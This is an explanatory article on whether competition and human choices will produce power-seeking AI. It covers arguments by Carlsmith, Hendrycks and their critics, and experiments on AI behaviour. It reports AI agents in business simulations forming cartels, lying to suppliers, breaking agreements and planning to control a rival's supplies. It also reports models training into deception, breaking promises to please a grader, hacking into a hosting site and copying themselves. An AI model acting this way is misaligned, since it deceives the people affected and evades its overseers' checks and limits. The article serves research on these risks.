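# Humans deliberately building power-seeking AI systems

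## What the argument says and how it differs from instrumental power-seeking

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long worried that capable AI systems will seek power, that is, act to gain or keep resources, access, influence or freedom from interference. Most explanations treat this behaviour as an unwanted side effect. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) add that people have their own reasons to build, buy and copy AI systems that gain power, because such systems may get more done for their owners. All three writers are from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

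Two imaginary cases show the difference. In the first, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone tells an AI to fetch coffee. The AI works out that it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it resists being switched off, although its owner never mentioned survival. In the second, an owner tells an AI to make as much money as it can and to win influence over a market, and gives it a bank account for the purpose. This AI also gains power, but it does so because its owner asked it to.

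Both are AI agents, which are AI systems that act in the world to reach a goal, with some independence from the person who set it. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Making as much money as possible is an open-ended goal, one with no natural stopping point and few set steps. Russell's example is persuasive because fetching coffee does have a stopping point.

The builder's intent comes in degrees. Power-seeking is intended when the builder wants the AI to gain power. It is knowingly risked when the builder does not want it but chooses goals, permissions or weak limits knowing that they make it likely. For example, a firm might see its sales agent open accounts nobody approved, then give the next version a higher sales target and no spending cap. Power-seeking is unintended when the builder neither wants nor expects it, as in the coffee example. Knowingly risked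 power-seeking is the hardest to identify from outside because it depends on what the builder knew.

It also matters whose power grows. An agent that wins contracts and lobbies officials in its owner's name makes the owner more powerful, and the owner may be able to take back everything the agent holds. An agent that copies itself to a server its owner does not know about gains power for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about both. They describe governments that could use AI for surveillance and censorship, and companies that could use it to manipulate customers and make citizens harder to hear. In those cases the AI is a tool for someone else's ambitions. They also describe people who hand over decisions bit by bit because it is convenient, so that the AI comes to hold power without having sought any. In practice these categories overlap, because an agent needs passwords, money and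 discretion to gain much for its owner, and it could use them for itself if the owner lost control of it.

### The instrumental argument

The coffee case belongs to a line of reasoning that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke into six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that give power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy, and that plan using a model of the world good enough to show what power over people would do for them. The premises are that (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to do so; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause damage on the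 order of a trillion dollars; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and had raised it above 10 percent by May 2022.

The argument depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence. Power helps with objectives almost by definition, because money, computing capacity and continued existence all give an agent more options. An agent that plans, understands its situation and has a faulty objective will therefore tend to find power worth having, whatever the objective is. This kind of power-seeking is instrumental because it arises from power's usefulness for some other goal, though nobody asked for it. Carlsmith treats the connection as an empirical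 claim that could turn out to be false. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends current to only one of two towns, but never considers hacking into more computers to do so. Training might produce many systems like that.

The builders in this argument want useful systems. Carlsmith explains what he means by an incentive with an example about tables. If people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are "incentives" to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire and even if buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones.

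Carlsmith also considers designers who think a system will probably seek power in unwanted ways and deploy it anyway. He classifies this as "unintended", though he concedes in a footnote that the choice "isn't particularly principled". His argument therefore includes power-seeking that designers knowingly risk. This matters when comparing him with Hendrycks, because an incident in which a company ignored warnings about its own agent could count as evidence for either man's position.

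### What the 2023 texts claim

The *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues sorts catastrophic risks by cause: intentional (malicious use), environmental or structural (the race between rival developers), accidental (organisational failure) and internal ("rogue AIs", systems that pursue goals against human interests). Under malicious use, they argue that agents differ from tools because people can give an agent a dangerous goal to pursue, and that malicious actors could create rogue AIs on purpose, as the makers of a crude program named ChaosGPT tried to do in 2023. The motives they list are a wish to cause harm, a belief in accelerating technology (some adherents welcome AI as humanity's successor) and a conviction that AIs deserve rights and freedom. None of these is a desire for personal power, and in these cases, where the *Overview* attributes the clearest intent to builders, the AI would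 hold most of the power.

The paper discusses power-seeking separately under rogue AIs, the internal cause, and mostly restates the instrumental argument, crediting Carlsmith. It discusses people who build such systems at two points. It first suggests that a bad actor might give agents ambitious goals and, since AIs are likely to be more effective when unrestricted, might also supervise them too little. It cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has speculated that someone like Vladimir Putin could do this. The passage's heading is about people who develop power-seeking AIs with malicious intent, but the bad actor it describes wants an effective agent for his own ends and never asks for one that seeks power. His ends are malicious, and the power-seeking emerges in the same way as in the coffee case. Depending on what he understands about his agent, he has either knowingly risked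 this or failed to foresee it.

Companies come next. They "may feel compelled" to give capable AIs more tasks, either to get ahead of competitors or to keep up. Perfectly aligned systems, which would do only what their designers intend, are harder to build than flawed ones that still look good enough to deploy, and some of the flawed ones may seek power once in use. Hendrycks and colleagues compress the case into three premises, which they call plausible but not certain:

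1. There will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
2. Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still be attractive to deploy, partly because of competition.
3. Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

These premises closely resemble Carlsmith's second, third and fourth, but omit the date. The first describes an incentive to build powerful agents, which need not be power-seeking. In the last, "deliberately" describes the agents, not their makers. In this summary, competition produces agents that their makers control badly.

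The authors recommend that AI systems refuse open-ended assignments, such as making as much money as possible, until research has shown that such work is safe. This is a reason to think that some makers would know what they were risking, because a company that read the warning and sold the service anyway could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

Hendrycks, writing alone, gives competition a larger role. He comes closest to describing a motive for building power-seeking AI when he briefly suggests that an agent that gains influence and resources will be better at accomplishing its creator's goals, which helps ensure that people keep adopting it. This is one of several traits that he speculates might help an AI spread, along with being useful, merely appearing useful, and preserving itself. He adds that the agent might also secure its place by influencing or coercing its own user. That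 could help the agent spread too, but nobody has a reason to build an agent that would do this to them.

Hendrycks also predicts that corporations and governments will adopt the most effective agents they can get in order to beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He bases this on a scenario he calls hypothetical and far from certain. In it, companies give their agents side constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its goal. Some less responsible companies replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and agents under the looser rule tend to do better because they have more options. Later, companies give agents vague, open-ended tasks, along with bank accounts, control over other AIs and the authority to hire and fire. Humans stop checking on the agents after months or years in which nothing has needed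 correcting.

People make choices throughout this story, but some understand what they are choosing better than others. The company that rewrites the rule about the law knows what it is permitting, while the company that drops its checks after a year without incidents may believe that its agent is safe.

Hendrycks then argues that AI can become selfish without engineers designing it to be. Some AI researchers may suppose otherwise, he writes, but this is "simply not so" where natural selection operates. Whether the conditions for natural selection hold for AI is disputed separately. "Selfish" has a technical sense here, covering behaviour that spreads one's own kind at others' expense, with or without the intention of doing so. An AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless often qualifies. An AI can do this without seeking power, so proof that selection favours selfish AI would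 not by itself show that it favours power-seeking AI.

The *Overview* has a section on evolution that draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, and it is inconsistent about how much the people involved understand. Hendrycks and colleagues write that where unselfish AI is clearly less competitive, some competitors will select the selfish kind. They also point to developers who carry on despite admitting that future versions of their systems may lead to extinction. Both passages describe people taking a risk knowingly, but in the story that illustrates the section, people spread deception and self-preservation "unwittingly", by making more copies of whichever models perform best.

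### Two earlier statements

The bluntest version of the claim predates both texts. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote that AI that acquires power would be more useful than AI that does not, and that this gives some people an incentive to build and deploy it. These people need not be malicious. The incentive is to build AI that acquires power, whereas the later premise is only about powerful agents. But the claim is a single sentence in an appendix, included to motivate research on "power aversion", which would train models to avoid gaining more power than they need. Hendrycks and Mazeika give no example of anyone acting on the incentive.

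Elsewhere in the appendix they argued that political leaders have a reason to build power-seeking AI, since leaders see a strategic advantage in having the most intelligent and powerful systems. They quoted Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark is weak support for the claim, because Putin was talking about who would lead in a technology. The power at stake belongs to that leader, and a ruler who wants the most powerful AI in the world may well want one that obeys him in everything. A year later, the *Overview* reuses the remark under its heading about malicious intent, where it illustrates what a bad actor might do rather than an incentive for political leaders in general.

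The idea that people might make dangerous AI on purpose is older still. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) complained that most work on AI safety dealt with mistakes, and predicted that people would deliberately build hazardous intelligent systems, just as they already write computer viruses. Their list of possible makers includes militaries seeking dominance, governments seeking hegemony, corporations seeking monopoly, criminals and doomsday cults. They were writing about malevolent AI, which overlaps only partly with power-seeking AI. A doomsday cult, for example, may have little use for an agent that accumulates money. The militaries, governments and corporations fit better, since they all want power and would use AI to get it. However, Pistono and Yampolskiy offer these only as plausible motives, and don't say whether an AI would have to seek power of its own to satisfy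 them.

### The version that needs evidence

These texts support the view that fully intended power-seeking comes mainly from malicious or ideologically driven builders. Little evidence is needed to show that such people exist, but much more to show that they will control systems capable enough to matter. For companies and governments, the texts best support a claim about knowing risk, rather than the broader prediction that competition will lead people to build power-seeking AI on purpose. Under pressure from rivals, companies and governments will choose ambitious goals, wide permissions and loose constraints because these help agents achieve more, even though they know that such agents tend to gather power.

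That claim depends on at least three conditions. First, agents that gather power must serve their principals better than agents that don't, and by enough for rivals to notice. Otherwise, competition won't push others to build them. Second, the people choosing to build them must have some idea of the risk. If they have none, the case is the one Carlsmith describes. Third, some of the power an agent gathers for its principal must end up beyond the principal's control. Otherwise, the result is a stronger company or state with an obedient machine, which may be very bad for everyone else but is a different danger from agents that seek power over humans for themselves.

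## Theory: whether competition rewards building AI that seeks power

Hendrycks's prediction that power-seeking agents will spread relies on a general theory of natural selection, for which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions in 1970. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks lists car designs, languages and legal systems among the things that meet them.

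AI development easily meets the conditions for natural selection. Agents vary because companies and armies adapt general models to different jobs. Traits persist, even when engineers train a model from scratch, because developers reuse designs and training data and imitate their rivals' successes. Some agents spread more than others because buyers prefer them and developers copy the ones that sell. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

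He concludes that selection will certainly act on AI and that only its intensity is uncertain. He expects it to be intense if AI adapts quickly, many different agents exist and their makers compete hard. This is difficult to dispute, but the three conditions don't determine the direction of change. Browsers, for example, became more secure under the same conditions. Predicting that agents will come to seek power therefore also requires a claim about which traits help an agent spread.

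### Why weaker limits could help an agent

Hendrycks's main claim of this kind is about side constraints. He argues that an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. The first agent can still choose any legal plan, so its most profitable plan is at least as profitable as the second agent's, and more profitable whenever breaking the law would earn more than any legal plan. Hendrycks notes that this agent may seldom break the law but will do better when breaking it is useful.

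How much an agent gains from permission to break the law depends on enforcement. Suppose the best legal plan earns $100,000, while an illegal one earns $150,000 but carries a 10 percent chance of a $200,000 fine. The illegal plan then earns $130,000 on average. If the chance of a fine rises to 30 percent, the average drops to $90,000, less than the legal plan earns, so permission to break the law is worth nothing. The argument also assumes that everyone treats an agent with this permission the same as one without it. If banks and customers refuse to deal with an agent they know is allowed to break the law, it loses options that an agent required to obey the law keeps.

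The same reasoning applies to limits on gathering power. An agent that may freely open accounts and acquire computing capacity can do everything a more restricted agent can do, and more. However, Hendrycks concedes in an appendix that seeking power can make an agent less fit. An agent that hoarded its resources might lose to one that used them to create other agents to help it. He also doubts the old thought experiment about an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, because such an AI would compete badly against others without that obsession. Whether gathering power helps an agent compete will therefore vary from one market to another.

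### A worked example

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, describes how selection changes a population. Hendrycks cites it without writing it out. Its simplest form is:

change in share = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ mean fitness

The covariance measures how strongly the trait is associated with spreading fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents with weak side constraints hold 10 percent of a market and spread 1.2 times as fast per round as agents with strict ones. A round might be a year of purchases and new versions. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, the covariance is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness, or 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. Mean fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. Dividing the covariance by mean fitness gives a change of about 0.018, so after one round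 the agents with weak constraints hold about 11.8 percent of the market.

Now suppose instead that buyers penalise misconduct, by cancelling contracts or suing, so heavily that these agents spread only 0.9 times as fast as the others. The two cases soon diverge:

| Rounds | Share if they spread 1.2 times as fast | Share if they spread 0.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 9.1% |
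| 10 | 41% | 4% |
| 20 | 81% | 1% |

Even a modest advantage or penalty is enough to determine whether a trait takes over most of a market or nearly disappears. Whether the trait is rewarded or penalised depends on who selects the systems and what they want. A firm that looks only at sales figures may favour an agent that misleads customers, while a hospital that would have to pay for a privacy breach may favour one that is strict about privacy.

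The short form of the equation assumes that copies keep the trait. The full equation adds a term for changes during copying, and that term can outweigh selection. If developers found and retrained a fifth of the new agents with weak constraints in each round, the number with the trait would change by a factor of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and their share would shrink even though the market still favoured them. But developers can only retrain agents whose misconduct they notice.

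### The domestication objection

The main objection to Hendrycks comes from the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfish AI follows. They argue that the conditions are minimal and cover both animals breeding in the wild and animals bred by people. Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that AI undergoes natural selection, but then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

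Boudry and Friederich call evolution domestication when humans control reproduction. Animals that escape this control go feral, and AI would do the same if it copied itself and competed for resources without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be very dangerous. But humans decide which AI systems to train, release and withdraw, and GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, and developers could likewise select for docility in AI.

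They argue that competition need not undo this, citing aviation and nuclear power as evidence. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of electricity, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

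These cases show that competition can reward safety, but both industries also had strict regulators. And passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, since a crash could kill them. The owner of an AI agent, however, may profit when it deceives a regulator or sabotages a competitor, while others bear the harm. Buyers are therefore more likely to reject agents that cheat them than agents that cheat others for their benefit.

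Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot easily list the ways it might fail, and engineers understand deep learning systems far less well than they understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, but admit that breeding also produced surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous.

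Another difficulty is that people who buy agents mostly see results. Hendrycks expects them to copy whichever agents succeed, including those that use harmful or illegal methods undetected. Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that a selfish AI might pretend to be docile to survive selection, but answer that this is close to circular because the AI would have to be selfish already. Their answer does not cover the simpler case in which buyers reward profit and cannot see how agents earn it. Agents that cheat will then spread even if none of them cares about surviving. Domestication could therefore produce traits that nobody chose, much as in what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result.

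### Hendrycks's answer, and what survives the objection

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in his appendix. He argues that people who select AI systems have little freedom, because they must choose whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already counts as natural selection. A developer who selects against selfishness in an agent may also make it less competitive, and someone else can build the selfish version.

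His starkest example is a hypothetical war. Leaders estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Hendrycks thinks rational leaders may accept the risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction. Because these leaders know what they are risking, the example supports the claim that people knowingly risk creating power-seeking AI better than it supports a claim about blind evolution.

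His answer shows that breeders may be unable to choose freely. But it does not restore the inference from wild animals to AI, because a breeder under competitive pressure still selects for whatever wins, which for airlines turned out to be safety. The dispute is over whether the factor in the worked example is above or below 1 for power-seeking agents, which neither side has measured.

The objection is much weaker against the idea that people will build such agents deliberately. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders", and point out that people have bred some dogs to fight. If an army selected the AI systems that were most lethal to its enemies, those systems would be domesticated in this sense, and dangerous. Boudry and Friederich also cannot rule out that someone will deliberately set up a truly Darwinian contest. They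 quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of the factory that makes them, as part of a military effort to breed the ultimate soldier.

A company that wants an agent to amass money and influence could breed for that, as people breed fighting dogs for aggression. But dog breeders usually want the dog to obey its handler, and the company would want the agent to hand over what it gains. Deliberate breeding could thus produce AI that seeks power for its owner and stays under the owner's control. It could also accidentally produce AI that escapes that control, just as dogs bred for aggression sometimes attack their owners.

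### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels revived the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. This distinction closely matches the one between domesticated and feral AI. One of its ecosystem examples is Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved in Tierra although nobody selected for them.

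Müller and colleagues worry that breeding AI could weaken human control. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not help an animal escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the biologists' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour the systems best at evading control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

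Boudry answered in the same journal in July with a commentary condensed from a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026). In the essay, he points out that programmers have selected chess computers for skill for decades without making them harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone does not create a wish to dominate, but weaker evidence about agents with bank accounts and access to other computers, because a chess program can only choose moves.

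Müller and colleagues had objected that even if a company breeds its models for docility, others may later select for different traits. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, markets may reward speed over safety, and attackers will want offensive ability. In the essay, Boudry accepts that this may happen, but replies that humans are still doing the breeding, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type, just as dog breeders produced both poodles and huskies. But buyers of AI agents have less varied tastes, because firms competing in one market mostly want agents that increase their profits.

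Boudry replies that people are responsible for the harmful traits. He and his critics disagree about whether to call the process Darwinian, but they all expect some people to select AI for harmful purposes.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can only judge it by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also assert that making AI more useful makes it harder to control. If so, competition will tend to erode control. But they cite Hendrycks for the argument and offer no new measurement, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

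As evidence that the danger is close, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this copying did not result from evolution, but say that it makes the move to an ecosystem possible. Agents built to earn the money that pays for their own computing could move further in that direction if they also copied themselves.

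A later essay, *What Does AI Want?* (Boudry, 2026), argues that current language models do not deceive in the biological sense, because deceiving people does not help a deployed model spread. That last claim is doubtful for a commercial product. If customers keep paying for an agent because it has convinced them that it is more useful than it really is, its developer has a reason to make the next version similar.

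Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, through accident or malice, and expects a long contest between them and defenders, like the one over computer viruses. The line between breeding and an ecosystem remains vague, however. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For example, an agent that cannot copy itself, but that thousands of customers may copy and alter, is hard to classify because humans make every copy but nobody controls them all.

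### Whether anyone would build it in

An older argument is that AI will not want power because it never had to evolve. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued that humans have both because both helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, while an AI has whatever goals its makers give it. They therefore considered an accidental takeover unlikely, but they also wrote that AI will almost certainly be used as a weapon.

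In the online argument that followed, LeCun came close to saying that nobody would build such a drive into a machine. A transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, records his view that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes.

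The comparison fails where the builder's interests differ from everyone else's. A car without brakes is useless to its driver, but an agent without legal limits may be worth more to its owner than one with them, as in the fines example. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that people have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release dangerous AI, whether out of stupidity or, more likely, greed for power.

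LeCun offered Facebook as an example of how companies correct bad objectives, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Stuart Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had already given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Facebook had chosen a target that served its business, without intending to build a machine that sought power. This is also the most likely way for a company to end up with a power-seeking agent. An agent told to make as much profit as possible, and left free to decide how, can seek power without anyone programming it to.

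LeCun also maintained that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Even if he is right, that is reassuring only if nobody wants to design one, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe malicious builders who do.

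## Experiments: what AI does when given ambitious goals and rivals

Researchers have given AI models many open-ended goals like those Hendrycks and colleagues advised against, mostly in games and simulated markets. These tests can show whether an ambitious goal makes a model cheat or gather power, and sometimes whether doing so helps it reach the goal.

Early evidence came from text adventure games. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of these games in which the player chooses how the story continues and earns points for reaching goals. The researchers also used a language model to label the scenes for power gained, harm done and ethical rules broken, so that each agent received separate scores for success and for conduct. They found some tension between success and good conduct, but agents steered towards less harmful choices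 could behave better and still play competently, which suggests that restraint need not hurt performance much. The games are weak evidence about markets, however, because a story's writer decides whether treachery is rewarded.

### Training on what persuades an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each write pairs of sales pitches for the same product. Another language model simulated twenty customers, who chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained them to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for voters and with social media posts about news stories.

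The instructions told the models to stay truthful, and El and Zou did not intend to reward lying. But the customers judged only the pitches, so a false claim could win if it sounded good. Afterwards, a stronger model compared each message with the original product description, biography or news article and flagged false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second version of the training. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9 percent of its contests against the untrained one.

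| Model and task | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages flagged as false, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although most messages still contained none. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models.

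But lying and winning are less closely connected than the paper's abstract suggests. Qwen misrepresented products about 40 percent more often, but its sales barely rose, while Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models that El and Zou trained by different methods. In the abstract's election figures, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

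El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the result with simulated customers. So the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the comparison cannot show whether the false claims were the reason.

The experiment supports the worry that buyers who see only results can produce traits that nobody chose. Deception differs from power-seeking, but it can help a candidate win power in an election. A campaign that trained its model on voters' reactions without checking for falsehoods might make the model deceptive by accident.

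### Running a business against rivals

Vending-Bench is closer to the assignment that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. In this test, created by the AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is the average of five such years. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location.

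Futurism reported that in an early contest, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation. When competitors grew desperate for stock, Claude sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

Newer versions of Claude have not behaved steadily better or worse. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the earlier models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview engaged in practices such as forming cartels, lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 engaged in only one of these practices, price fixing, and did so less often than the earlier models.

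The other tactics reappeared in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a competing distributor. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

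In July 2026, Andon Labs pitted Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated first, persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercutting them. Opus 5 went further, breaking 11 agreements, and won with a record profit of $11,182.

Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies is a clear case of instrumental power-seeking, because the model was assigned to make money and planned to use this control as a means to that end. But the power would belong to the business, and therefore to the model's principal.

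Opus 5's victory suggests that dishonesty can help a model win, but a single contest cannot separate the effect of dishonesty from that of skill. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 outperformed Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone. Opus 4.8 behaved better but did poorly, and its good conduct may not be the reason. Andon Labs found that at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to compress its memory more than twice as often. It also did badly on Blueprint-Bench 2, which has no competitors to cheat and tests whether models can draw floor plans from photographs.

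A better test of Hendrycks's argument about side constraints would run the same model with and without a rule against lying and collusion, then compare the profits to measure what the rule costs. This test would still leave out some costs that a real business faces, such as penalties if it is prosecuted for running a cartel.

Models may also suspect they are in a simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some safety evaluations. A suspicious model might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or fix prices because it thinks nobody will get hurt. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had also put agents in charge of seven real vending machines, with real customers and real money.

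### Learning to please the grader

Such behaviour can come from training as well as from instructions. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards good work.

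*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a capability training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

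The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before seeing any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did after reading those in favour of finishing, so those documents changed little. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended on the expected score.

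The researchers saw a similar trend across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the disagreement was over trivial matters such as quotation marks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests for research purposes. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such work to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. They warn that building such models could uncover abilities much worse than anyone expected.

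The main result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

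Reward-seeking is also different from power-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but does not, because a grader would probably notice. Such a model might misbehave once it believes that nobody is checking. Models recently hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, attributes the incident to this pursuit of high scores. If that is right, seeking a good grade can lead a model to take access that nobody gave it. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might also seek good grades to avoid modification or gain influence later, but their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that seeks the grade for its own sake.

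### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation also applies to reinforcement learning. The population is now the set of answers that a model might give. An answer's fitness is the factor by which one step of training changes its probability, so an answer that becomes twice as likely has a fitness of 2. These factors average 1, so the division by mean fitness drops out:

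change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness

This short form holds for traits visible in the answer itself, such as flattery, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model produces it. If answers with the trait tend to earn higher rewards, the trait spreads, even when the reward has nothing to do with it, but it must first appear in some answers.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint about the answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. With four options, guessing scores 25 percent and following hints that are right half the time scores 50 percent, so following those hints earns more reward than guessing. After 100 steps of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in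 a separate test. The equation closely predicted the change.

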